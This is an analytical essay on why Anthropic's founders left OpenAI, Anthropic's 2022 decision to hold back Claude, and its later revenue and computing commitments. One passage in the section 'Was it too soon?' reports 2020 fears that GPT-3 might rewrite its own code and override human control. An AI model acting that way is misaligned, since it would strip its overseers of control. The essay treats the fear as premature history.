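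In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei denied that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialization. He said they had built GPT-3, the model that OpenAI commercialized, and that "I was involved in commercialization." He described the disagreement as being about "how do you do it?"

Both accounts could be accurate. People often dislike a decision, help to carry it out and then leave over something else, and Amodei was answering a question about why he left. Where the accounts conflict, neither is very strong evidence. Roose spoke to more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to 量子位 (QbitAI), in *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another Chinese report on the article. But Long does not say whether the claim about commercialization comes from one of those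 documents or from somebody's memory. Amodei was speaking as the head of a company that sold AI to businesses and needed billions of dollars from investors. Someone in that position would deny having opposed commerce whether or not it was true.

His statement that he took part is a little more persuasive than his denial. Anthropic attracts customers and recruits partly by not being OpenAI, so it gains nothing obvious when its chief executive says he had a part in OpenAI's first product. But Hagey and Jin report that he often felt OpenAI gave him too little credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he might enjoy claiming some.

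Amodei's late-2020 memo on market and public-good companies is better evidence than either, because he wrote it before Anthropic had anything to sell. He classed OpenAI as a market company, whose products would eventually include AGI, and his ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) mentions a memo on "M" and "P" companies, which is almost certainly the same one. It gives the memo as an example of the long documents that some colleagues found inspiring and others heavy-handed.

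The memo is imperfect evidence. Amodei was about to start a company and had reason to describe OpenAI as the wrong kind, especially if he hoped colleagues would join him. Outsiders also know the memo only from journalists' descriptions. But it is consistent with what OpenAI wrote the same month, that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI was passing on what the group had told it, so the two accounts aren't independent and their agreement counts for less. Even so, it would be odd for people who were content with how much OpenAI was selling to describe their plans this way to both friends and managers.

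The founders seem to have objected to the share of a laboratory's effort that goes into products, which Amodei would ideally have kept to a quarter. When he wrote the memo, OpenAI had been offering its first commercial product for about six months. If he already considered it a market company, he must have been judging it more by its leaders' direction than by its sales. He had some grounds for this. In the post announcing his departure, OpenAI put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships together, and praised her leadership of the API's launch. It said the aim was to bring research, product and safety closer to one another.

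The 75/25 split is hard to reconcile with the same-path view, at least as an account of what Amodei wanted in December 2020. He could still have wanted to launch the GPT-3 API, since a quarter of OpenAI's effort was enough to run a private test with selected developers. The split does not show whether he would have kept to a quarter as the models grew more expensive.

We can infer little from the founders' public silence at the time. OpenAI's announcement quotes Amodei telling coworkers that "we share the same goal" of safe AGI, but people often say such things when they leave. The founders were also negotiating with OpenAI. According to QbitAI, the two sides code-named the talks "The Divorce" and discussed how many staff the group could take, how long each side should refrain from poaching, and whether they could criticize each other in public. The popular story that the founders left over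 commercialization spread without any statement from them. More than a year later, Shevlane wrote that they had not publicly criticized OpenAI, and that many onlookers had inferred that they left over its commercial incentives, with the API as the usual example.

### Was it too soon?

In Hao's account, as summarized in SuperSummary's study guide to her book *Empire of AI*, OpenAI's safety staff worried that GPT-3 was especially good at generating code. They feared that a program that could write effective code might rewrite its own and override human control. OpenAI launched the API in June 2020 anyway. The safety staff kept asking for tighter controls afterwards, but the leadership mostly overruled them.

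The fear looks premature in hindsight, since GPT-3 could write short programs but had no means of changing itself through a text box. At the time, though, the staff had watched each model do things that the one before could not. Their belief in 2020 matters more than its accuracy for judging what they would have done in charge.

The study guide needs to be read with care because it compresses a long chapter into three paragraphs and calls Amodei the head of safety when he was vice president of research. It also refers to "the safety team", which overlapped with Anthropic's founders but was not the same group. Still, the guide is consistent with Hao's report that Amodei wanted to hold GPT-3 back and with Cameron's story of the delayed paper. At least some of the founders would probably have launched later than June 2020.

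None of these accounts gives a date that Amodei or his allies proposed instead, or a test that they wanted GPT-3 to pass first, so we don't know how much later they would have launched the API. When Amodei explained in 2024 why he had left OpenAI, he said he wanted a cautious and honest way forward, but he did not complain that OpenAI had launched the API too early. The requests for tighter controls after the launch also suggest that the safety staff were trying to change the API's rules rather than shut it down.

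### Customers, contracts and Microsoft

The founders' objections are easier to document when they concern buyers and contracts. The earliest came in 2017, when OpenAI was short of money and Brockman and Sutskever proposed raising it by auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments. Insiders called this the "Countries Plan". Long reports that Amodei emailed them that December, objecting that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Hagey and Jin add that he thought selling AGI to powers such as Russia and China was close to treason, and that he considered quitting. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

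An email from the time is stronger evidence than a later interview. In this email, Amodei was worried about who the buyers would be and what they would do, which doesn't show that he opposed selling text completions to Reddit.

The 2019 Microsoft deal shows more closely how Amodei approached commercial terms. OpenAI's charter had a "merge and assist" clause, which Tech Brew explains would require OpenAI to stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and give its resources to that developer instead. The New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained Amodei's notes. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal, with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found that someone had added a provision allowing Microsoft to block any merger.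 He says Altman denied that the provision existed until he read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this.

Long's summary of Roose's reporting differs on one point. It says that Altman told Amodei Microsoft would not accept the demand, and that Amodei did not believe him. Such discrepancies are normal after seven years, but they are a reason not to rely on the details of any single scene.

The list of demands supports Amodei's 2024 statement that there was a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal, but that the deal was not why he left. He was bargaining over conditions, and people who reject an investment outright don't usually rank their terms for accepting it. The condition he cared about most would also have been expensive, because an investor has good reason to pay less for a company that promises to stop competing if someone safer pulls ahead. If Amodei had been running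 OpenAI and had insisted on this condition, Microsoft might have offered less money or none. He would then have had to choose between the clause and the supercomputer he wanted for GPT-3, and nobody knows which he would have picked.

During GPT-3's private test, according to Long, Amodei asked Altman for a list of approved customers and received one. He later claimed to have discovered a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. His request supports his claim that he was involved in commercialization and shows that he wanted to know who was getting access, but it does not show that he would have approved fewer customers. His reported complaint was that the second list was hidden from him, and the account does not mention any company on it that he wanted to refuse.

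These three episodes are the best evidence from inside OpenAI for the different-manner view. In each, Amodei was concerned with the buyers, the contract or the honesty of the process, and did not demand that OpenAI earn nothing.

### Who got to decide

In recent years Amodei has talked less about methods and more about people. In 2024 he said that anyone with a vision of how to develop AI should go off with people they trust and carry it out, since arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive. He refused to discuss whether the other side had been dishonest. A year later he told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, and that otherwise "you're just contributing to something bad." In a 2026 Bloomberg interview reported by Business Today, he said he saw no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share.

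Amodei's rivalry with Altman was very public by then, and Anthropic benefits from an explanation that makes Altman look untrustworthy. But other evidence suggests that Amodei did not invent the complaint later. At the time, he kept notes on occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. Hao reports that before leaving OpenAI, Amodei and others told individual board members that Altman let people who disagreed believe they had a say over the Microsoft deal and the deployment of GPT-3 when he had already settled both. That complaint is about how Altman made the decisions, and someone could make it whether they wanted a later launch or the same date.

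There was ordinary rivalry too. In November 2019 Altman promoted Dario Amodei and assured the board by email that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". By March 2020, according to Hagey and Jin, the executives were on such bad terms that Altman had them write reviews of one another, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. The API had by then begun as a research tool but had not launched, and Brockman was one of the three people who later signed the launch post. Any objection the Amodeis raised to the product that spring was therefore also an objection to a project of Brockman's, and even they would find it hard to say afterwards how much of it was about safety. Hao concludes that the split was also about power, and that Dario Amodei wanted more control over AI development so that he could follow his own values.

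Distrust explains the departure rather well. It fits the notes, the hidden customer list, the complaints to the board and Amodei's condition for staying, that he report directly to the board. It is much less useful for predicting how the founders would have run OpenAI. An executive who distrusts the person in charge of launches will want to take over the decision whether he would launch sooner, later or on the same day, and he no longer has that grievance once he is in charge. The remaining evidence from 2020 is the memo's smaller share for products, a wish for less publicity and a probable delay of unknown length, all from a time when Amodei did not have to pay OpenAI's bills.

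## The chatbot Anthropic did not release in 2022

By 2022 the founders had bills to pay and could decide what to launch. Anthropic had a working chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT but did not release it. No rival had a hit product that Anthropic had to respond to, so the founders apparently had a real choice between releasing and waiting. If they waited for the reasons they later gave, the decision is better evidence of how they would have run OpenAI than Anthropic's later sales are.

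### What existed, and when

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public, according to the company's strategy essay *Core views on AI safety*. The essay, published on 8 March 2023, the month Claude went on sale, is the earliest public account of the decision.

Tom Brown gave a looser chronology in a 2025 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*. In Anthropic's first year, he had built the system for training models and found the computing power to run it. He recalled that a version of Claude was running as a Slack bot "maybe nine months" before ChatGPT, which would be about the end of February 2022, but he then said it was in the summer. One of his interviewers remembered having the bot in Y Combinator's own Slack, so at least a few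 outsiders were using Claude before ChatGPT existed. A Reuters investigation from June 2026, republished by Inside Retail, dates Claude's training to early 2022.

People often misremember dates by a few months, and an error of that size would greatly change the length of this delay. Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic held Claude back for "roughly six months", which would mean the delay began in September 2022, six months before the March 2023 release. If the delay is measured from spring 2022, when Anthropic trained the model, it lasted ten months to a year, though any developer would have spent some of that time on testing.

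Restraint explains only part of the wait. In a February 2026 interview with the investor Nikhil Kamath, reported by NDTV, Amodei said Anthropic had not wanted to set off an arms race and felt free to release Claude once another company had started one. If so, his reason for waiting ended when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Claude took at least three more months to go on sale, and a wish not to go first cannot explain that delay. The slower-path view is supported only by the three to six months from the summer, when the founders were unsure whether to launch, to the end of November.

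### The reasons given

Nobody at Anthropic published an explanation in 2022. The closest thing is the company's statements about its plans, some of which the researcher Andy Matuschak has collected in *Anthropic AI*. In May 2021, when announcing that it had raised $124 million, Anthropic described its goal as making fundamental research advances and then deploying the resulting systems. In a March 2022 interview, Daniela Amodei called the company a "focused kind of research bet". The founders had therefore stated a preference for research before ChatGPT drew interest to their delay. But because they already planned to do research first, they gave up less of their plan by waiting.

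The later explanations differ in emphasis, and they put an increasingly high price on the delay.

| Account | Reason for waiting | Cost mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Safety research came first; care over showing off frontier abilities | None |
| Amodei at the CFR, 2025 | Unsure of the model's safety; did not want to "kick off a race" | "Real commercial consequences" |
| Brown, in InfoCaptor, 2025 | Unsure whether a launch would be good for the world | A late start on the systems needed to serve users |
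| Amodei to Kamath, in NDTV, 2026 | An arms race would leave too little time to build safely | "Very commercially expensive"; probably the lead in consumer AI |

Anthropic's 2023 essay covers the decision in only two sentences, in a list of the kinds of research the company does. Just before them, Anthropic says that it rarely publishes work on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress, and that it tries to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Elsewhere in the essay, it warns that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic was therefore already worried about races in March 2023, and Amodei later gave that worry more prominence and described what the company gave up by not releasing the chatbot.

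Even the essay is not neutral, because it came out more than three months after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic had good reason to explain why it was late. But it gives the delay much less weight than Amodei did in 2025. The CFR's president, Mike Froman, had put to him a cynic's view that Anthropic's mission was all marketing and asked for examples to the contrary. Amodei offered the delay as one of them and said it had "set the culture of the company".

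Brown's version is the most persuasive because it is the least flattering. He doesn't describe a firm decision. He says the founders didn't know when they started whether they would make a product at all, and by 2022 they hadn't thought through how the company would do good in practice. He concluded that they had hesitated too long over building the systems to serve customers. Someone who wanted to impress an audience with Anthropic's principles would have told the story differently, although admitting to early confusion does appeal to startup founders.

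There is also some second-hand evidence that Anthropic had a policy of building frontier models for research but letting others release first. In online discussions years later, people outside the company recalled hearing this in 2022. One of them said he heard it from Amodei himself in late October. Others who knew the company well had never heard of such a policy. If the October recollection is accurate, the race explanation predates ChatGPT's release by about a month.

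Amodei's two reasons would have led to different conduct at OpenAI. A company that is unsure whether its model is safe should wait until it has tested the model, whatever its competitors do, while one that is afraid of starting a race should wait only until somebody else has started it. Anthropic waited for somebody else to start the race. The 2023 essay explains the release by saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller, and does not mention any safety test that Claude had passed. "Smaller" also implies that some gap remained, so Anthropic was apparently willing to release a model slightly better than anything on the market, but not one that was much better.

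### What the founders gave up

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, treats the delay as a costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study of how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. There are four ways to incur the cost:

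- making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break
- spending money at the outset that cannot be recovered
- taking on costs that fall due later
- paying up front in a way that the sender can recoup over time

The study puts Anthropic's delay in the third group. It argues that by waiting until another company had a similar product on the market, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. Helen Toner, a co-author of the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising an OpenAI competitor.

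The case does not fit CSET's definition well. Anthropic made no public promise in 2022 that it could have backed down from, and it disclosed the delay only after it ended, so the signal had no audience at the time. The secrecy does help show what the founders wanted, though. In the summer of 2022 they could not expect restraint to win them customers or recruits who knew nothing about it, unless they already planned to tell the story later. They have told it often since, which suggests that the cost belongs in the fourth group, costs the sender can recoup.

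When they held Claude back, Anthropic's founders had some idea that it was worth money. Several of them had been at OpenAI when tens of thousands of people applied to use GPT-3, and Amodei told Kamath that "we could see the power of the models". But they could see that without foreseeing that a chatbot would become the fastest-growing consumer product in history. OpenAI's own staff did not foresee it. According to an account of the launch quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

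If people inside OpenAI were wrong by a factor of more than ten about their own product, Anthropic's founders can hardly have known that they were turning down that kind of success. When Amodei says Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision, he is describing how things turned out. The founders probably thought they were giving up something like a year's head start in selling API access, plus some fame. That was still a real sacrifice for a new company, though not one worth billions of dollars.

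It is also doubtful that Anthropic could have taken the consumer lead by releasing its chatbot in 2022. Besides a trained model, a company needs enough chips running around the clock to answer every user, and software to share the work among those chips. Brown said that Anthropic would not have had the infrastructure to launch in 2022. Amodei told the CFR that the company "arguably had the opportunity" to seize the ChatGPT moment, but it is hard to see how if Anthropic could not have served even a small fraction of ChatGPT's first million users.

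### Other reasons to wait

The lack of infrastructure that Brown described was partly a result of the founders' doubts. He said they put off building it because they were not sure they wanted to launch. A company that cannot serve customers has to wait, but founders who had wanted from the start to sell a chatbot would have begun work on the servers earlier, and might have had them by the summer.

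The same goes for the lack of a finished product. Claude was a bot in a messaging program, and Anthropic had nobody assigned to turn it into something people would pay for. Ben Mann said in a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in Thompson's *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), that he started the product team from scratch and "convinced the whole company" that it needed a product instead of being only a research company. He didn't say when. If his colleagues needed convincing, this is better evidence for the slower-path view than the delay itself, because it concerns whether to sell anything at all. It also shows that at least one founder pushed for a product and persuaded the others.

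Doubts about safety, the other half of Amodei's 2025 explanation, are hard to tell apart from ordinary product caution. A chatbot that insulted its first users or gave them dangerous advice could ruin a company with no reputation, so the company's leaders would want to know how the model behaved even if they cared only about money.

Anthropic's funding only partly explains why it held Claude back. With the money it raised in 2021 and Bankman-Fried's investment, it did not need revenue from Claude to survive the year, so it could afford to wait. But OpenAI was also well funded, with Microsoft's backing, when it had a similarly strong new model in GPT-3, and it chose to sell access through an API.

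Other companies were waiting too, which is a harder problem for the slower-path view. By Amodei's account, "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful these models were in 2022, and none had released a chatbot like Claude. OpenAI was one of them. According to the Reuters investigation, some of its employees were working on a "super-assistant" while its co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface, and at one point OpenAI's leaders considered launching an assistant in March 2023. So OpenAI under Altman also spent the summer of 2022 without launching a chatbot. Waiting a few months was normal for an AI laboratory that year, and Anthropic's founders might have waited even if they would have run OpenAI exactly as Altman did.

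OpenAI, however, had been selling access to its models for two years by then, while Anthropic sold nothing until March 2023, at least seven months after it had a bot that outsiders could try. The founders' delay is unusual mainly because it covered every kind of sale, including the restricted API access that OpenAI had already shown to be workable.

In the earlier example, a decision like this had a probability of 0.2 on the same-path view and 0.5 on the slower-path view. Starting from even odds and setting Anthropic's growth aside, those figures would lower the probability of the same-path view to about 29 percent. But 0.2 is too low if a new company with no servers, no product team and money in the bank would often have waited anyway. Raising it to 0.4 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers the probability of the same-path view only to about 44 percent. Nobody can measure these probabilities,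 but 0.4 seems closer to the truth than 0.2 for a company that had never sold anything.

### Did word of Claude hasten ChatGPT?

Anthropic's restraint may not have achieved its purpose. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI heard rumors in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman then told employees to produce a competing one as fast as possible. One of the four described the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November, about four months before the date OpenAI had been considering for its assistant.

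The claim that a rumor led OpenAI to bring its launch forward rests on anonymous sources. They spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were fierce competitors preparing to sell shares to the public. The story would suit people at either company, since Anthropic's supporters could use it to show that OpenAI rushed, and OpenAI's could use it to show that Anthropic was in the race from the beginning. Still, four people gave a consistent account, which makes it more than gossip. It is also plausible, because companies often bring a launch forward when they hear about a competitor, and the product already existed in two partial forms.

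If the story is true, Amodei's statement that "probably the world gained a few months" needs a qualification. Suppose Anthropic could have launched in August 2022 and OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March 2023. Anthropic's waiting then delayed the start of the race by about three months compared with an August launch. But the race still began about four months earlier than it would have if Anthropic had never built Claude, so building the model where competitors could hear about it did about as much harm as withholding it did good.

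The founders could not have intended OpenAI to hear about Claude, so none of this changes what they wanted. But it shows how little control a company has over this kind of delay. A company that holds back a chatbot to avoid a race must also keep it secret, and Anthropic had let people at Y Combinator use Claude through a Slack bot, though no source connects that bot with what OpenAI heard. The story also complicates the counterfactual, because if the founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been no Claude to hear about, and OpenAI might have launched its chatbot in the spring of 2023 whether or not any of them objected to an earlier date.

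### From Anthropic to OpenAI

The founders' 2023 essay set out a rule of releasing a model only when it was not far ahead of what the public could already use. If the founders had followed this rule at OpenAI, it would have been much more expensive than it was at Anthropic. Open imitations of GPT-3 lagged so far behind that OpenAI might have had to keep GPT-3 off the market until 2022, earning nothing from it while paying to develop its successor. Anthropic had to wait only until OpenAI released a chatbot, which it could expect to happen sooner or later, but OpenAI was the leader and had no company ahead of it to wait for.

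Read literally, the rule would have allowed the launch of ChatGPT, which Amodei now describes as the start of the arms race. By November 2022 OpenAI was already selling API access to closely related models, so the chatbot was hardly ahead of the public state of the art. It added a free and simple way for anyone to use the technology. The founders might have objected anyway, because a mass-market product draws in competitors even when the model behind it is not new. GPT-3's researchers had worried about this kind of publicity in 2020. If the founders would have objected for that reason, the 2023 essay leaves out part of their reasoning, and nobody can say how long they would have wanted to wait.

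OpenAI also had to answer to Microsoft and to the developers who had built products on its API. Mann said in the same podcast interview that, while at OpenAI, he gave demonstrations to Microsoft to help raise its $1 billion investment and then moved GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had no customers and no partner waiting for a product. It also had few impatient employees, since Brown says that roughly the first hundred all came for the mission. Holding back was therefore much easier at Anthropic than it would have been at OpenAI.

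In another respect it was harder, because a company with uncertain prospects needs a successful launch more than an established leader does. Brown said that when Anthropic started it "didn't seem like we were going to be successful at all", and that its prospects remained unclear until its models became popular with programmers in 2024. If the founders were willing to let others go first when their own company might have failed for lack of attention, they would probably have wanted OpenAI to hold back too, at least for a few months. Their decision in 2022 doesn't show whether they would still have wanted this after a year, with Microsoft asking what its billion dollars had produced, because they never faced that situation.

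## Anthropic's growth and the case that it resembles OpenAI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic's founders no longer had to worry about starting a race, and their conduct from then on looks a lot like OpenAI's. Anthropic sold API access, opened a chatbot to the public, took billions of dollars from cloud companies and trained ever larger models. It had no sales at the start of 2023 and $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Someone who knew this history but not about the delay in 2022 would probably adopt the same-path view.

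### From an API to coding agents

Many of Claude's first customers in March 2023 were companies that built it into their own software. Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had tested it beforehand, and others had to apply for access, as developers had to for GPT-3 in 2020.

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a summary of Anthropic's pitch to investors. The company planned a frontier model, tentatively called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. It expected to spend a billion dollars over the next 18 months and to need about 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model. That is roughly 116,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 30 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

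A month earlier, in its essay on safety, Anthropic had said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Some of its supporters in the AI safety movement felt misled, especially because they learned of the plan from the press. Strictly speaking, the pitch did not contradict the essay, which was about publishing methods and demonstrating new abilities. Anthropic could have trained Claude-Next and kept it for research, as it did with the first Claude, but investors don't normally put a billion dollars into a model that won't be sold. The essay and the pitch also had different audiences, and the founders had reason to stress caution to one and ambition to the other, so their later actions are a better guide than either.

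In July 2023 Anthropic opened its chatbot to the general public. By then Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family, whose largest version, Opus, became popular with programmers. In October it released a test version of "computer use", which let Claude operate a computer on its own by clicking and typing. The feature worked poorly, but none of Anthropic's main rivals had released one like it.

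Claude Code followed in February 2025. A developer gives it a task such as fixing a bug, and it reads the program's files, edits them and runs tests. OpenAI released its own coding agents that April and May, according to Guo and colleagues. Big Technology reported that Anthropic had concentrated on programming partly because coders would quickly adopt a tool that worked and partly to speed up its own model development. Anthropic (2025) announced in September that it had over 300,000 business customers and that Claude Code was generating over $500 million in yearly revenue. By February 2026 Claude Code's run-rate revenue was $2.5 billion, according to the investment site Inter Capital.

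Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion by mid-2025, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. It raised another $13 billion that September, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. The last round valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In late 2025, Amodei already thought Anthropic could pass OpenAI as the world's largest AI company by revenue, according to Fortune (2026). He was about to ask investors for $95 billion and so had reasons to sound ambitious, but someone who regarded growth as a regrettable necessity would not talk this way.

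### What the revenue figures mean

Published figures for Anthropic's early revenue appear to conflict. Amodei told Big Technology that revenue had grown tenfold every year, from zero to $100 million in 2023 and from $100 million to a billion in 2024. But 金融界's *Anthropic IPO招股书曝光 2025财年营收达45.9亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the draft prospectus, gives 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion, up 1,088 percent, which implies revenue of only about $386 million in 2024.

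Amodei's figures are consistent with the prospectus if they were run-rates at the end of each year. Run-rate revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so in a fast-growing company it is far above revenue for the past year. Suppose the run-rate starts the year at $100 million and grows at a steady percentage to $1 billion. After a fraction *t* of the year it is 100 × 10ᵗ million dollars, and revenue for the whole year is the area under that curve, (1,000 − 100) / ln 10, or about $391 million, very close to the $386 million implied by the prospectus. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives a run-rate of $87 million for January 2024, which is also close to the assumed starting figure of $100 million.

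In the table below, the recognized revenue for 2025 and 2026 comes from Anthropic's filings, as reported by Guo and colleagues. The run-rates from the end of 2024 to May 2026 match those AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* collected from company statements. The July figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the October figure is an estimate by Guo and colleagues.

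| Period | Run-rate revenue | Recognized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $100 million at year-end | Not published |
| 2024 | About $1 billion at year-end | About $386 million (implied) |
| 2025 | $9 billion at year-end | $4.585 billion |
| January–March 2026 | – | $4.731 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $47 billion in late May | $11.555 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $65 billion at the end of July | $16.956 billion |
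| October 2026 | $80 billion at the end of the month (estimate) | Not yet published |

The second quarter's revenue multiplied by four is $46.2 billion, which is consistent with the May run-rate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. Third-quarter revenue was still about twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

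OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. The figure comes from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By August 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with a run-rate of $65 billion to OpenAI's $40 billion.

Axios cautions that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way, and Futurum Group thinks Anthropic's method inflates its figures. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon keeps part of the payment. Gross revenue includes the whole payment, with Amazon's share treated as a cost, while net revenue includes only what Anthropic receives. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces like Amazon's (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But for this alone to bring $65 billion down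 to $40 billion, the cloud companies would have to keep more than three-quarters of what their customers pay for Claude. That is implausible, so Anthropic very probably did overtake OpenAI.

### The same date and the same age

OpenAI reached the market first, releasing its API 33 months before Anthropic's and its chatbot about eight months before. But Anthropic moved faster for its age. It sold its first product when it was a little over two years old, whereas OpenAI was four and a half. Anthropic then took four months to get from an API to a public chatbot, compared with 29 months for OpenAI.

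Anthropic also earned more revenue than OpenAI did when its chatbot was the same age. ChatGPT was between two and three years old for most of 2025, when OpenAI earned $13.07 billion. Claude's public chatbot was between two and three years old from July 2025 to June 2026, and Anthropic earned about $19.7 billion in that period. The difference is larger if we count from each company's first API, because OpenAI's turned five in 2025 and Anthropic's turned only three in 2026.

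These comparisons favor the company that started later. OpenAI spent years finding out what people would pay for, and Anthropic, which started selling in 2023, could copy what worked. Anthropic also had better models to sell than OpenAI had at the same age, and the public already knew what they were. The comparison by age does rule out one version of the slower-path view, which holds that the founders dislike quick launches and would take their time in any market. In an established market, they went from first sale to mass-market product much faster than OpenAI had.

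The companies now differ most in their customers. OpenAI has by far the larger consumer business, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. PitchBook (2026) estimates that businesses provide about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and that more than 1,000 of them have contracts worth over $1 million a year. But Anthropic also has about 40 million smaller customers, according to Guo and colleagues, and they contribute roughly a quarter of its revenue.

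The founders followed OpenAI closely in choosing investors. OpenAI took money from Microsoft and spent much of it on Microsoft's computers, and in 2025 close to half of its $34 billion in costs still went to Microsoft. Anthropic has the same kind of relationship with several companies. It has committed to spend $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft, according to Reuters reporting summarized in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). Amazon agreed in 2026 to add to its $8 billion investment, with part of the money tied to commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Those terms give Anthropic an added reason to pursue sales.

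The terms differ in how much control they give partners, which Amodei has cared about since 2019, when he objected to Microsoft's veto over a merger. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that carry no ordinary votes and are held mainly by strategic business partners. Having several large partners also makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms.

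The founders became less selective about investors as the sums grew. In 2017 Amodei had considered quitting over a proposal to auction AGI to governments. In 2025, according to Big Technology, he argued within Anthropic for taking money from the Gulf states, which had $100 billion or more to invest. He wrote to staff that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, helped lead the February 2026 round. Selling shares to a government's fund is much less drastic than selling it AGI. Still, it would have been hard for Amodei to object to Microsoft's money without also ruling out money from the Gulf states.

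### How much of the growth did they choose?

Much of Anthropic's growth came from demand it did not control. Guo and colleagues report net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. In 2025, Anthropic had to limit heavy use of Claude Code because some developers were getting thousands of dollars' worth of computing for a $200 subscription.

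The founders did choose how much to spend ahead of that demand. In 2025, the last full year before its revenue caught up, Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion, or $2.76 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI's costs that year were $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, so the two companies were spending ahead of their income at about the same rate. Anthropic also hired heavily. Its target in 2023 was under 150 people, and by September 2026 it had 5,300 employees.

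Anthropic's contracts for computing power are stronger evidence that it resembles OpenAI than its revenue is. By November 2026 it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with about half due before 2031. The total was about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. When the commitments stood at $518 billion, Reuters reported that about 80 percent of them either could not be cancelled or required Anthropic to pay even if it did not use the capacity. Anthropic wrote of one deal in its prospectus, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

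Contracts like these are a costly signal of the opposite kind from a withheld product, because leaders who thought they might want to slow down a lot would have to pay heavily to do so after signing. Nolan gives a more mundane reason for signing them. Short-term computing power costs Anthropic much more than long-term capacity, and in the third quarter it helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. But locking in a lower price saves money only for a buyer who expects to need the capacity. The contracts therefore commit the founders to a very large business, though not to releasing every model quickly, since they could use the capacity to serve existing models while holding back new ones.

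Amodei also still wants research to move fast. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus describes a core plan of "closing the loop", in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted the biggest possible jump in scale and argued that release should wait. In Anthropic's business after 2023, the push for scale is easy to find, but the case for delaying release is harder to find.

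### The business OpenAI began in 2020

Anthropic's main business, charging customers by usage, was also OpenAI's original one. According to Guo and colleagues, usage-based customers brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79 percent of revenue, and subscriptions provided the rest. For Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, API customers pay $4 per million tokens (word fragments) they send and $20 per million they receive.

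All the reasons OpenAI gave for launching its API in June 2020, such as paying for research and being able to cut off misuse, would apply to Claude. Anthropic also continued OpenAI's approach by selling Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020.

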